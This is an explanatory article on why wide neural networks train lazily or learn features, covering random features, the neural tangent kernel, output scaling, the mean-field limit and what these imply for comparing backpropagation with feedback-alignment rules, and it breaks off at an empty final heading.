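# Feature learning in narrow networks, random features in wide networks, and what this means for comparing learning rules

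## What is a network's width, and what does its hidden layer represent?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a computer tunes until the function's outputs match a set of examples. The network computes at least one row of intermediate numbers, called a hidden layer, between its input and its output. The network's width, written N, is how many numbers, or units, that row contains. Widths vary widely even within one paper. In *Random feedback weights support learning in deep neural networks*, Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2014) used 1,000 hidden units to classify handwritten digits and only 20 to imitate a linear function.

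A network can fit its training examples in two ways. Training can change the hidden layer until its units respond to features that matter for the task, or it can leave the hidden layer about as random as it was at the start and find a good way to combine the units' outputs. Which of these happens depends heavily on both the network's width and some scaling choices that usually change with it. This matters when comparing training methods, because they differ mainly in what they do to the hidden layer.

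### The two-layer network

A network with one hidden layer has two layers of weights:

$$h_i(x)=\varphi(w_i\cdot x),\qquad f(x)=\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}a_i\,h_i(x)$$

Here x is the input, a list of numbers such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. Hidden unit i multiplies those numbers by its incoming weights w_i, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function φ. A common choice for φ is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The N resulting numbers, h(x), are the hidden layer's representation of x. The readout weights a_i combine these numbers into the output f(x). Dividing by √N keeps the output before training at about the same size for any width, since a sum of N random terms typically grows like √N. The constant α, the output scale, can stay at 1 for now.

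For example, a network with N = 4 and two numbers as input might start with random hidden-unit weights of (1, 1), (−1, 2), (2, −1) and (−1, −1), and readout weights of 1, −1, 1 and 1. For the input (1, 1), the four hidden units' sums are 2, 1, 1 and −2. The ReLU turns the last into zero, so the representation is (2, 1, 1, 0). The readout computes 2 − 1 + 1 + 0 = 2, and dividing by √4 gives an output of 1.

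Now suppose the right answer was 2. The error e, target minus output, is 1. Training tries to shrink a loss, here half the squared error, summed over all the examples. Gradient descent does this by working out how the loss slopes with respect to each weight and moving every weight a small step downhill. With step size η, the two updates are

$$\Delta a_i=\eta\,\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt N}\,e\,h_i,\qquad \Delta w_i=\eta\,\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt N}\,e\,a_i\,\varphi'(w_i\cdot x)\,x$$

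where φ′ is the slope of φ (1 for an active ReLU unit, 0 for a silent one). With η = 0.2, the readout update alone changes the readout weights to 1.2, −0.9, 1.1 and 1, and the output rises from 1 to 1.3. If the hidden weights take their step as well, the representation itself moves, from (2, 1, 1, 0) to (2.2, 0.8, 1.2, 0), and the output reaches 1.62.

### Fitting data with a random hidden layer

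Leaving the hidden weights unchanged is sometimes a handicap, but it makes the problem much easier. With the w_i fixed, the output is a weighted sum of known quantities, so finding the best readout is linear regression, which has no local minima worse than the global minimum. Hidden units with random incoming weights that never change are called random features.

In 2007 Rahimi and Recht, in *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines*, turned the idea into a practical method, and their reasoning runs through an object that the theory of wide networks relies on: the kernel. A kernel takes two inputs and returns a number for how similar they are. Over a whole data set it fills a square table, with one row and one column per example. Any representation yields such a table, since one can multiply two activity patterns unit by unit, add up, and divide by N. For the four-unit network at its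 starting weights, with inputs A = (1, 1), B = (1, 0) and C = (−1, −1), the table is:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| **B** | 1 | 1.25 | 0 |
| **C** | 0 | 0 | 1 |

We can use these numbers to predict how training the readout changes the network's outputs. The step above, on input A, raised the output at A by 0.3, raised the output at B by 0.2, and left the output at C unchanged. Each change is the matching entry in row A multiplied by the step size and the error. The table therefore determines how much learning from one example affects the output on another, and it stays fixed if the hidden layer never changes.

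Each entry in the table is an average over N random units, so as N grows, the table approaches a limiting kernel that depends only on the distribution of the random weights. Rahimi and Recht used sines and cosines of random projections as features and showed that, for any given pair of inputs, the probability that the average over N random projections differs from the true kernel value by ε or more is at most 2·exp(−Nε²/2). For N = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, the bound is a little over 1%.

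Rahimi and Recht used random features for speed. Fitting a linear model to a few hundred or thousand of them avoids the enormous table that half a million examples would require. On Adult, a data set of 32,000 examples, they got 14.9% test error in nine seconds with 500 random cosine features, compared with 15.1% in seven minutes for an exact kernel method. On a harder data set about forest cover, 5,000 such features gave 11.6% error, while the exact method reached 2.2%. Random features built from randomly placed grids also reached 2.2%. Whether random features are good enough therefore depends on the task and the kind of feature.

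### Lazy training, feature learning and compression

Ordinary training updates both layers, but it doesn't always produce a hidden layer shaped by the task. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) introduced the term lazy training for the case where a network behaves throughout training like its linear approximation around the starting weights. All the weights may move, but each moves so little that the hidden layer's representation hardly changes. The output still changes a lot because many tiny movements add up.

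Lazy training is close to fitting a readout on random features, but the small changes in the hidden weights also contribute to the output. The neural tangent kernel, the table that governs lazy training, includes this contribution.

Feature learning, also called the rich regime, is training in which the representation changes substantially with the task. Researchers disagree about the exact definition, but Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) report in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that they agree on a minimum requirement that the hidden activity for a given input must move away from its starting value. Karkada (2024), in *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes*, describes the lazy and rich regimes as ends of a single scale. Once a wide network trains stably and at a sensible speed, the only real choice left is how large to make the updates to its hidden representation.

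The output scale α controls that choice. With a large α, tiny weight changes can produce the required output, whereas a small α requires larger ones. Simon and colleagues illustrate this with a 200-unit network that learns to copy a three-unit one, repeating an experiment by Chizat and colleagues. With a small output multiplier, the hidden weights grew and clustered around the directions of the three units to be copied. With the same width and a multiplier 300 times larger, the weights barely moved, even though the loss fell.

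*The Influence of Learning Rule on Representation Dynamics in Wide Neural Networks* (Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2022) uses the inverse measure, richness γ₀, which equals 1/(α√N) in the notation above. The two runs with 200 units had γ₀ values of 10 and about 0.03.

One well-studied benefit that a hidden layer might gain by changing during training is compression, the loss of sensitivity to input directions that do not affect the label. Suppose that in the four-unit example the correct answer depended only on the first of the two input numbers. Any response to the second number would then be noise. Paccolat, Petrini and colleagues (2020), in *Geometric compression of invariant manifolds in neural nets*, measure compression by comparing the hidden weights on informative inputs with those on uninformative ones. In the example, the squared weights add up to 7 for each input number, a ratio of 1,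 so the starting network favors neither input. Feature learning can raise that ratio well above 1, but Paccolat and colleagues found that it does not change in the lazy regime.

### Learning rules and the weight transport problem

A learning rule is the formula that turns activity and error into weight changes. Simon and colleagues also count the starting weights and the step size as part of the rule, and these do shape the result. The standard rule is backpropagation, which computes the slopes for gradient descent by working backward from the output, layer by layer. *The brain as a blueprint* (2025), a survey of brain-inspired methods, still calls it the state-of-the-art way to train artificial networks.

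The reason to look for alternatives to the hidden-layer update above is that it contains a_i, the weight on the unit's outgoing connection. The update needs a_i to get the direction of the change right. The second unit in the example has a readout weight of −1, so raising the output means lowering that unit's activity, and without the −1 the update could as easily go the wrong way. An ordinary computer can read a_i from memory, but in a brain a_i would be the strength of a synapse at the far end of the neuron's axon, and the neuron would need that information back at its own incoming synapses.

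This is the weight transport problem. *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning* (Lillicrap, Cownden et al., 2016) credits the name to Stephen Grossberg and notes that Francis Crick raised the same worry. Chemical signals travel backward along axons, but orders of magnitude too slowly to solve the problem. *Direct Feedback Alignment Provides Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Nøkland, 2016) raises another objection, that backpropagation needs separate phases for responding and for learning.

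Researchers study alternatives to backpropagation to understand the brain and to ease demands on hardware. Bordelon and Pehlevan hope that knowing what each rule does to representations could help identify the rules behind changes that neuroscientists observe in real brains. On the hardware side, according to *Reconstructing Backpropagation from Forward Fluctuations in Noise-modulated Neural Networks* (2026), weight transport on a dedicated chip requires a separate backward data path, a memory that can supply the weights in transposed order, and strict synchronization between phases. Rules without these requirements can run on unusual machines, and *Diffusing Blame* (2026) cites a demonstration on photonic hardware, which computes with light. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), a survey of the alternatives, finds no family that drops all of backpropagation's implausible assumptions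 while keeping its scale and generality.

Three alternatives recur in the theory. Telling two of them apart takes a network with two hidden layers, with activities h⁽¹⁾ = φ(W⁽¹⁾x) and h⁽²⁾ = φ(W⁽²⁾h⁽¹⁾). Every rule here trains the readout in the same way, by its true gradient. For each hidden layer, the rule supplies an error signal δ, and the weight change is proportional to δ times the activity coming into that layer. With constant factors left out, the signals are:

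| Rule | Signal at the upper hidden layer | Signal at the lower hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | $\delta^{(2)}=e\,a\odot\varphi'$ | $\delta^{(1)}=(W^{(2)\top}\delta^{(2)})\odot\varphi'$ |
| Feedback alignment | $\delta^{(2)}=e\,b\odot\varphi'$ | $\delta^{(1)}=(B\,\delta^{(2)})\odot\varphi'$ |
| Direct feedback alignment | $\delta^{(2)}=e\,b_2\odot\varphi'$ | $\delta^{(1)}=e\,b_1\odot\varphi'$ |
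| Error-modulated Hebbian rule | $\delta^{(2)}=e^2\,h^{(2)}$ | $\delta^{(1)}=e^2\,h^{(1)}$ |

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication unit by unit, and φ′ stands for the slopes at that layer. Feedback alignment, due to Lillicrap and colleagues, replaces the outgoing weights with fixed random numbers b and B. Direct feedback alignment, due to Nøkland, sends the output error straight to each hidden layer through that layer's own fixed random weights. With a single hidden layer, the two rules are the same. The Hebbian rule, in the version that Bordelon and Pehlevan study, strengthens connections between units that are active together, especially on examples with a large error. The error enters squared, so the hidden layer gets no information about whether the output was too high or too low.

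### The puzzle

Suppose the earlier four-unit network is trained for one step with feedback alignment, using fixed feedback weights of 1, 1, −1 and 1. The readout weights start at 1, −1, 1 and 1, so the second and third hidden units get a signal of the wrong sign. The usual measure of this mismatch is gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between a rule's hidden-layer signal and the true gradient signal. Here it is −1/3. The hidden update alone would lower the output from 1 to 0.9, away from the target of 2. But the readout is updated in the same step and the output rises to 1.22, so the network improves despite the hidden update.

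That is a single step in a toy example, and Lillicrap and colleagues found that over longer training the feedback alignment signal comes to point roughly the same way as backpropagation's. But the worry also applies at full scale. For years, papers on biologically plausible learning treated an accuracy of around 98% on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, as a sign that a rule could train deep networks. Illing, Gerstner and Brea (2019), in *Biologically plausible deep learning*, tested how accurate a network could be on MNIST without training the hidden layer at all. When each hidden unit saw only a small patch of the image, fixed random weights with a trained readout reached 98.4%, and random filters of a type common in vision models reached 98.9%. Backpropagation, in a network with the same patches, reached 98.8%. When every hidden unit saw the whole image, random weights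 did clearly worse than backpropagation, so the patches accounted for some of the random networks' accuracy. Illing and colleagues suggested that researchers in the field test their models on other data sets.

If a random hidden layer is enough for a task, a good score on that task is weak evidence that a rule trains hidden layers well. A rule whose hidden updates are useless or mildly harmful could still score well because of its readout. Bordelon and Pehlevan show theoretically that, in the extreme case of an infinitely wide network in the lazy regime, standard feedback alignment is indistinguishable from training the readout alone.

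The natural check is a frozen-hidden control, which fixes the network's hidden weights and trains only the readout. Lillicrap and colleagues ran this control on their linear task, with 30 inputs, 20 hidden units and 10 outputs. Training only the readout hardly reduced the loss, while feedback alignment and backpropagation both drove it rapidly toward zero. The very small starting weights probably slowed the readout's learning, but the readout was also limited because 20 fixed linear units keep at most 20 of the 30 input dimensions, and no readout can recover the rest.

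## Why does a very wide network barely change its hidden layer?

Twenty hidden units with frozen incoming weights were too few for the linear task that Lillicrap and colleagues set. Thousands of units are often enough, because the readout can combine thousands of random features. Under a common scaling, a network that wide barely changes its hidden layer even when all its weights are trained, because small changes in many units add up to the needed correction in the output.

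### How small changes add up

In the two-layer network with the output scale α set to 1, the output is the sum of the terms a_i φ(w_i·x), divided by √N. The starting weights a_i and w_i have typical sizes that do not depend on N. For one training example x with error e, gradient descent changes unit i's incoming weights by

$$\Delta w_i=\frac{\eta}{\sqrt N}\,e\,a_i\,\varphi'(w_i\cdot x)\,x$$

Only the factor 1/√N depends on the width, so each hidden weight vector moves by an amount of order 1/√N. Each unit's activity changes by about φ′ times Δw_i·x, which is also of order 1/√N.

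The readout then adds up these N small changes:

$$\Delta f=\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}a_i\,\Delta h_i\;\approx\;\eta\,e\,|x|^2\cdot\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}a_i^2\,\varphi'(w_i\cdot x)^2$$

The change in the output is a sum of N terms, multiplied by one factor of 1/√N from the update and another from the formula for the output. Together these factors make 1/N, so the change is an average, which doesn't shrink as N grows. The output therefore changes by an amount of order 1, about the same at any width.

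The squares in that average matter. The readout weight a_i appears once in the unit's update and again in the unit's effect on the output, so its sign cancels and every active unit pushes the output the same way. If the units changed by the same amounts in random directions, most of the effect would cancel. Here are the sizes involved when the hidden layer has to raise the output by 1 and the readout weights are about 1 in size:

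| Width N | Multiplier 1/√N | Change in each unit | Output change if the units' effects align | Output change if they are random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | about 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | about 0.01 |

The activities themselves are about 1 in size, so the relative movement is about 0.1 with 100 units and 0.01 with 10,000.

Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, measured how much the weights changed in ReLU networks with three hidden layers, trained on 128 MNIST digits for about 131,000 steps. The relative change in the first and last layers of weights fell as 1/√N with width N. The relative change in the weights between hidden layers was smaller, of order 1/N. But each unit receiving those weights has N of them, and their changes add up. According to Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2024), in *Infinite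 Limits of Neural Networks*, the total input to such a unit still changes by order 1/√N.

### The neural tangent kernel

When weights move this little, a linear approximation describes the network well. Write θ_p for the individual weights, counting both layers. Near the starting weights,

$$f(x)\approx f_0(x)+\sum_p \Delta\theta_p\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial\theta_p}$$

where f₀ is the output before training and the slopes keep their starting values. A gradient step on a training example x′ with error e changes each weight by η·e times its slope at x′. Substituting that into the approximation gives the change in the output at any other input x:

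$$\Delta f(x)=\eta\,e\,\Theta(x,x'),\qquad \Theta(x,x')=\sum_p\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial\theta_p}\,\frac{\partial f(x')}{\partial\theta_p}$$

The function Θ is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, introduced and named. For the two-layer network it has one part for each layer of weights:

$$\Theta(x,x')=\underbrace{\frac1N\sum_i h_i(x)\,h_i(x')}_{\text{readout weights}}+\underbrace{(x\cdot x')\,\frac1N\sum_i a_i^2\,\varphi'(w_i\cdot x)\,\varphi'(w_i\cdot x')}_{\text{hidden weights}}$$

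The readout part is the table of similarities from the previous section. For the four-unit network and the inputs A = (1, 1) and B = (1, 0), the two parts are:

| Pair of inputs | Readout part | Hidden part | NTK |
|---|---|---|---|
| A with A | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| A with B | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| B with B | 1.25 | 0.5 | 1.75 |

In the earlier example, a step on A with η = 0.2 and an error of 1 raised the output from 1 to 1.62. The NTK predicts a rise of 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. The other 0.02 comes from the readout weights and the hidden activities changing at the same time, which a linear approximation leaves out. In a ReLU network where no unit switches on or off during the step, this extra term is exactly η²e²|x|²f(x)/N. With 10,000 units and the other numbers unchanged, it would be 0.000008.

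Jacot and colleagues proved that, before training, the kernel of a very wide network is practically the same for every random draw of the weights. This is because each part of the kernel's formula is an average over N random units, as with random features. The limiting kernel depends only on the depth, the nonlinearity and the spread of the starting weights.

Jacot and colleagues also proved that the kernel stays constant during training. Each term in the averages changes by order 1/√N, so the averages change by at most that order. They showed that a unit's activity and outgoing weights change at a rate of at most a constant divided by √N, multiplied by their current size and the size of the error. Over a fixed training time, even one with thousands of steps, these changes add up to only order 1/√N.

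The experiments compared networks of 500 and 10,000 units per layer, each from ten random starts. After 200 steps, the kernels had visibly grown in the narrower networks but had hardly changed in the wider ones. A larger kernel acts like a larger step size, which may explain why the narrow networks learned faster.

### A linear equation for the errors

With a constant kernel, one can work out the course of training without running it. Suppose there are m training examples, and let **e** be the list of their m errors. Let K be the m-by-m table of NTK values for every pair of examples. Each example's error changes the outputs at all the others by the amounts in K, so for small steps the errors obey

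$$\frac{d\mathbf e}{dt}=-\eta K\mathbf e,\qquad\text{with solution}\qquad \mathbf e(t)=e^{-\eta Kt}\,\mathbf e(0)$$

This equation is linear even though the network is a nonlinear function of its input and its weights. The solution breaks the errors into separate patterns, the eigenvectors of K, and each pattern decays exponentially at a rate set by its eigenvalue.

The four-unit network is far too narrow for its kernel to stay constant, but its table for A and B gives a simple example. Errors on A and B in the proportion 3 to 2 belong to the eigenvalue 4 and shrink more than five times as fast as errors in the proportion 2 to −3, which belong to the eigenvalue 0.75. A and B are similar under the kernel, so training moves their outputs in the same direction faster than it moves them apart.

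The spread can be much larger with real data. For 512 MNIST digits, Jacot and colleagues found that the largest eigenvalue, for a pattern nearly the same on every digit, was 0.0457, about 42 times the second largest, 0.00108. They suggest this spread as a reason to stop training early, since the patterns learned most slowly are often noise.

If K is invertible and training continues until the errors vanish, the output at a new input x is

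$$f_\infty(x)=f_0(x)+k(x)^{\top}K^{-1}\,(y-f_0(X))$$

Here k(x) lists the NTK values between x and each training example, y lists the targets, and f₀(X) lists the starting outputs on the training examples. Apart from the random starting function f₀, this is kernel regression, a standard statistical method much older than the NTK. Kernel regression predicts the output at a new point as a weighted sum of that point's similarities to the training points, with weights that fit the training data exactly.

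### Random features and tangent features

The NTK has two parts because the readout weights and the hidden weights both contribute to the change in the output. Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2023), in *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks*, write the linear approximation of a two-layer network in a form that separates the two contributions:

$$f(x)\approx f_0(x)+\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_i \Delta a_i\,\varphi(w_i\cdot x)+\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_i a_i\,\varphi'(w_i\cdot x)\,(\Delta w_i\cdot x)$$

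The first sum is a readout on random features, and the second is a linear model on a different set of functions, often called tangent features. With ReLU units, each tangent feature equals one input times a fixed random weight when a fixed random unit is active, and zero otherwise. A network with 784 inputs, one for each pixel of an MNIST digit, and 1,000 hidden units has 1,000 random features and 784,000 tangent features.

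Neither set changes during lazy training, so Lee and colleagues describe it as a random-features method whose features are the gradients. But its predictions differ from those of a readout trained on ordinary random features. Suppose the four-unit network's kernel stayed fixed and training on A alone raised the output at A by 1. Training only the readout would then raise the output at B by 1/1.5, or about 0.67, while training both layers would raise it by 1.5/3 = 0.5.

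The hidden layers' share of the change in the network's output grows with depth. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi, 2025) gives a formula for infinitely wide ReLU networks which implies that every layer of weights contributes equally when the network is trained and tested on the same input. With ten layers, the readout therefore accounts for only a tenth of the change. Lee and colleagues compared training every layer with training only the readout in networks with three hidden layers of 8,192 units. The predictions from training every layer followed the NTK theory closely and differed noticeably from those for training the readout alone.

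The frozen-hidden control keeps the random features and removes the tangent features. A fully trained network can therefore do better than this control while its representation stays practically the same, so a gap between the two scores doesn't prove feature learning.

Under some scalings, training a wide network amounts to training only its readout. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, note that this happens in a network with one hidden layer under PyTorch's default scaling. The step size has to shrink in proportion to 1/N to keep training stable, and if all weights share that step size, the hidden layer's contribution to learning disappears as N grows.

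### Can a lazy network transfer what it learned?

Engineers often use transfer learning, training a network on a task with plenty of data and then reusing it for a task with less. This usually relies on the network having learned a useful representation from the first task. Yang and Hu argue that an infinitely wide lazy network gains nothing from this pretraining.

In the simplest version, the engineer discards the old readout, freezes the hidden layer and trains a new readout on it. The result depends on the hidden layer only through the readout part of the kernel, which is the average of h_i(x)h_i(x′) over all units. Pretraining changes that average by only order 1/√N, so in the infinite-width limit the new readout learns exactly what it would have learned on an untrained network. Yang and Hu prove that the same holds if the engineer replaces the readout and then trains all the layers.

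One test of the argument used Word2Vec, a method that learns a list of numbers for each word by predicting words from their neighbors. Good lists can be used to solve analogies such as "man is to woman as what is to queen?" After training on a 100-million-character sample of Wikipedia, an infinitely wide network under a scaling that allows feature learning got 43.3% right. The lazy limit got 0.0%, because it is effectively guessing among about 71,000 words. This test is especially hard for a lazy network because each word has its own input, so no two words start out more alike than any others.

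The theorem does not cover cases where the old readout carries over to the new task. Yang and Hu also tested one such case, in which a network saw one example of each of five handwritten characters and then had to tell new examples apart. A linear network in the lazy limit reached 41.7% accuracy, where chance is 20%. A linear network with feature learning and only eight hidden units reached 64.5%.

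The online essay *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features* makes the argument informally. One objection in its comments is that a feature need not be a single unit. A weighted combination of many units can change a lot even if no single unit does, and the network's output is itself such a combination. The author agreed that some combinations change by order 1, but suspected that only those that follow the output's own gradients do. In most other combinations, the units' small changes cancel.

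St-Arnaud and colleagues similarly argue that it is too simple to call the NTK regime free of feature learning. They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on part of the same Wikipedia text and measured how much the last hidden layer changed. With 10,000 units per layer, the largest change in a single unit averaged about 0.1, but the change in the whole layer, measured as the length of the vector of changes, was 4.9. With 30,000 units, the figures were 0.14 and 10.6. They also prove that the inner product of two inputs' hidden activities keeps changing during training, even in the infinite-width limit.

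Their theorem is compatible with Yang and Hu's because the two measure change differently. If each of N units changes by order 1/√N, the vector of changes has length of order 1. The vector of activities has length of order √N, so the relative change still vanishes as N grows. The inner product in the theorem is a sum over the N units, but a new readout depends on their average, where a change of order 1 in the sum disappears. The experiment is harder to interpret because even the largest single-unit change grew with width, when in theory it should shrink. These runs may not have been close to the limit.

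St-Arnaud and colleagues also object that Yang and Hu's results rely on networks without a nonlinearity. That is true of the Word2Vec experiment, but Yang and Hu's general theorem covers deep networks with tanh units or a smoothed ReLU. Adding a nonlinearity would also not have helped the lazy network much on Word2Vec. By a formula that St-Arnaud and colleagues quote, any two words would then have the same correlation at the start, about 0.32 going into the second hidden layer, so the starting representation would still have no information about which words are alike.

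A commenter on the essay also pointed out that a network that keeps its readout starts the second task from the function it learned on the first. This can speed up training, and it affects the final predictions wherever the new data don't determine them. The essay's author accepted this and called it "the minimal amount of transfer learning possible." Starting from the old function helps only if its output is a good first guess at the new one. Suppose a network learns to output 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the new task swaps the two numbers. The old function is now a bad starting point, but a network with units that had come to detect cats could reuse them by reversing the signs of their readout weights.

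So the argument holds for learned features, though not for every possible benefit of pretraining. It also applies to lazy networks, not to all infinitely wide networks. *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks* (Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2025) analyzes infinitely wide networks that do learn features. In these networks, pretraining produces kernels that depend on the first task's data and labels. How much this helps depends on the amount of data in each task, how well the tasks match and how strongly the network learns features.

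### When the theorem applies

Jacot and colleagues' theorem applies as the widths of the hidden layers go to infinity one after another, with a fixed, finite data set, a fixed depth and a bounded training time. The proof also assumes a smooth nonlinearity, which excludes the ReLU. They think this assumption is probably unnecessary. Lee and colleagues proved a version in which all the layers widen together and training can go on forever. Their proof requires a step size below a threshold set by the limiting kernel, whose smallest eigenvalue on the training data must be positive. The gap between the network and its linear approximation is then of order 1/√N.

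For a network of finite width, Misiakiewicz and Montanari give a condition that shows what these assumptions are for. Let D be the distance the weights would have to move for the linear approximation to fit the training data. Let L be the fastest rate at which the output's gradients on those data can change as the weights move. Let s be the square root of the smallest eigenvalue of K, which is small when the gradients barely distinguish some of the training examples. If

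$$L\,D\le \frac{s}{4}$$

then there is a set of weights that fits the data and is close to the linear solution. In a smooth two-layer network with the scaling used here, L shrinks like 1/√N, while D and s settle at fixed values for a fixed data set. The condition therefore holds once the network is wide enough.

How wide that is depends on the data, so no particular width, such as 1,000 units, guarantees lazy training on every task. More examples tend to make s smaller and D larger, which calls for more units. In experiments, Lee and colleagues likewise found that the gap between a network and its linear approximation grew with the size of the data set and shrank with width. The gap can still be small on a realistic task. When they trained a convolutional network with 1,024 channels per layer on all 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the linear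 approximation tracked the network closely.

The theorem also applies only to networks much wider than they are deep. St-Arnaud and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the kernel varies greatly from one random start to the next if depth grows too large relative to width.

The remaining condition is the scaling, which the derivation took to be a factor of 1/√N in front of the sum and starting weights whose size does not depend on N. Atanasov and colleagues calculate that, with an output scale α and a step size adjusted to match, the inputs to the hidden units move by order 1/(α√N) per step. If α shrinks like 1/√N as the network widens, that movement no longer vanishes.

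## Is width itself the cause, or the way the network is scaled?

Widening a network makes its training lazy only when the output scale α shrinks too slowly with width. A large enough α makes training lazy at any width.

### Lazy training with a single weight

Chizat and colleagues argue that laziness comes from an often implicit choice of scale, and that almost any model with adjustable weights can train lazily if its output starts near zero. A model with one weight, w, is enough to show why. Its output is α(w² − 1), w starts at 1, and the target output is 1.

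| Output scale α | Weight that fits the target | Weight according to the linear approximation | Change in the slope of w² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.414 | 1.5 | 41% |
| 10 | 1.0488 | 1.05 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 1.00499 | 1.005 | 0.5% |

With α = 100, w² has to rise by only 0.01. The weight barely moves, and over that distance the curve w² is almost a straight line, so the linear approximation gives nearly the right answer. With α = 1, the weight has to move far enough that the bend in the curve makes the approximation less accurate.

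For the general case, Chizat and colleagues compare two effects of a gradient step: how much it lowers the loss, and how much it changes the model's slopes. Write the output as α·g(w), with starting weights w₀ and target y. For squared error, training is lazy when

$$\kappa=\frac{\|y-\alpha\,g(w_0)\|}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{\|D^2g(w_0)\|}{\|Dg(w_0)\|^2}\ll 1$$

Dg is the set of slopes of g with respect to the weights, and D²g is how fast those slopes change as the weights move. The formula does not include width. In the one-weight example, κ is 1/(2α), which gives 0.5, 0.05 and 0.005, close to the slope changes in the table.

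They also proved that if the output starts at exactly zero, the weights move by order 1/α over a fixed training time, and their path differs from that of the linear approximation by order 1/α². They divide the loss by α², which acts like a smaller step size and keeps the speed of learning about the same for every α.

The output has to start near zero because α also multiplies the starting output, and a large random starting output would need a large correction. Chizat and colleagues either subtract the starting output or create hidden units in pairs with the same incoming weights and opposite readout weights, so that the two units' contributions to the output cancel at the start.

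Even when the code contains no explicit α, the scale of the starting weights sets one implicitly. In a two-layer ReLU network, doubling all the starting weights multiplies the output by four, which makes training lazier to the same degree as multiplying α by four.

Chizat and colleagues tested this idea on VGG-11, a standard convolutional network, by training it on CIFAR-10 with values of α from 1 to 10 million while keeping the architecture fixed. Accuracy fell as α grew and then leveled off, which suggests that the network had become effectively linear. They also trained a version with eight times as many channels per layer. It reached 89.7% test accuracy at the usual scale and 61.7% at α = 10 million, where practically every ReLU unit responded to the same inputs after training as before. Since both runs had the same width, the difference came mainly from the scale, although they also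 used different step sizes.

For two-layer networks whose units' initial contributions average to zero, κ is at most of order 1/√N + 1/(α√N). With α = 1, both terms shrink as N grows, so a wide network becomes lazy. The same happens whenever α√N grows without limit, even if α shrinks, for example as 1/N^(1/4). The second term fails to vanish only if α shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N.

### The mean-field limit

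With α = 1/√N, the factor in front of the sum becomes 1/N, and the output is a plain average over the hidden units:

$$f(x)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}a_i\,\varphi(w_i\cdot x)$$

The gradient for each unit's weights now contains the factor 1/N as well. With a fixed step size, each unit would move by only order 1/N, and so would the output, so a very wide network would hardly learn at all. Multiplying the step size by N cancels the factor:

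$$\Delta w_i=\eta\,e\,a_i\,\varphi'(w_i\cdot x)\,x$$

Each unit's weights and activity now change by order 1 at any width. The change in the output is an average of these changes, so it is also of order 1.

The four-unit network shows why N drops out. Under the new scaling, its output for the input (1, 1) is 2/4 = 0.5, so with a target of 2 the error is 1.5. A step with η = 0.2 moves the representation from (2, 1, 1, 0) to (2.6, 0.4, 1.6, 0). Replacing each unit with 2,500 copies makes a network of 10,000 units, but the average is still 0.5 and the error 1.5, so every copy takes the same step as the original unit. The units of a real wide network are random draws rather than copies, but an average over many random draws is nearly as predictable.

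This suggests describing the network by how its units are distributed instead of listing them. Treat each hidden unit as a point θ = (a, w) in a space with one dimension for each of its weights. The other units influence its movement only through the error, and the error depends on them only through their average. In the limit of infinite width and small steps, the density of points, ρ, therefore obeys an equation of its own:

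$$\partial_t\rho_t=\nabla_\theta\cdot\big(\rho_t\,\nabla_\theta\Psi(\theta;\rho_t)\big),\qquad \Psi(\theta;\rho)=-\,\mathbb E\big[(y-f_\rho(x))\,a\,\varphi(w\cdot x)\big]$$

The symbol 𝔼 means an average over the training examples, and f_ρ is the output of a network whose units have density ρ. Every unit moves downhill on the function Ψ, which is low at weights whose contribution to the output matches the remaining error. As the units move, the error changes, and so Ψ changes too. The first half of the equation only expresses the fact that units can move but cannot appear or vanish.

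Four groups published versions of this result in 2018. Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018), in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, proved that training with a fresh example at every step follows the equation closely when N is much larger than D, the number of weights per unit, and the step size is much smaller than 1/D. They split Ψ into a part that draws units toward the target and a part that pushes apart units with similar contributions. In one test, a network with 800 hidden units learned to distinguish two clouds of points with the same center but different spreads. The lengths of the units' weight vectors followed the distribution that the equation predicted during training.

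Sirignano and Spiliopoulos (2018), in *Mean Field Analysis of Neural Networks*, proved convergence to such an equation as the width and the number of training steps grow together. They also showed that the trained weights of different units become statistically independent. Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden (2018), in *Trainability and Accuracy of Neural Networks*, calculated how much a finite network differs from the limit. They found, without a full proof, that the random differences are of order 1/√N during training and can shrink to order 1/N by the end.

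Mei and colleagues point out that training can miss the best possible network even though the loss is a convex function of the density ρ, because units must move continuously and cannot jump between regions. They proved that training converges close to the optimum when suitable noise is added to each step. Chizat and Bach (2018), in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models*, showed that infinitely wide networks can reach the optimum without added noise if the starting weights are diverse enough.

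The lazy limit and the mean-field limit are two ends of one family, parameterized by the richness γ₀, or 1/(α√N). The richness sets how far each hidden unit moves for a given change in the output. *Mean-field theory of two-layers neural networks* (Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari, 2019) includes the same factor in the equation for the density, where it multiplies the speed of every unit. As the factor goes to zero, so does the movement of the units, and the kernel stays fixed.

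### Where lazy training begins

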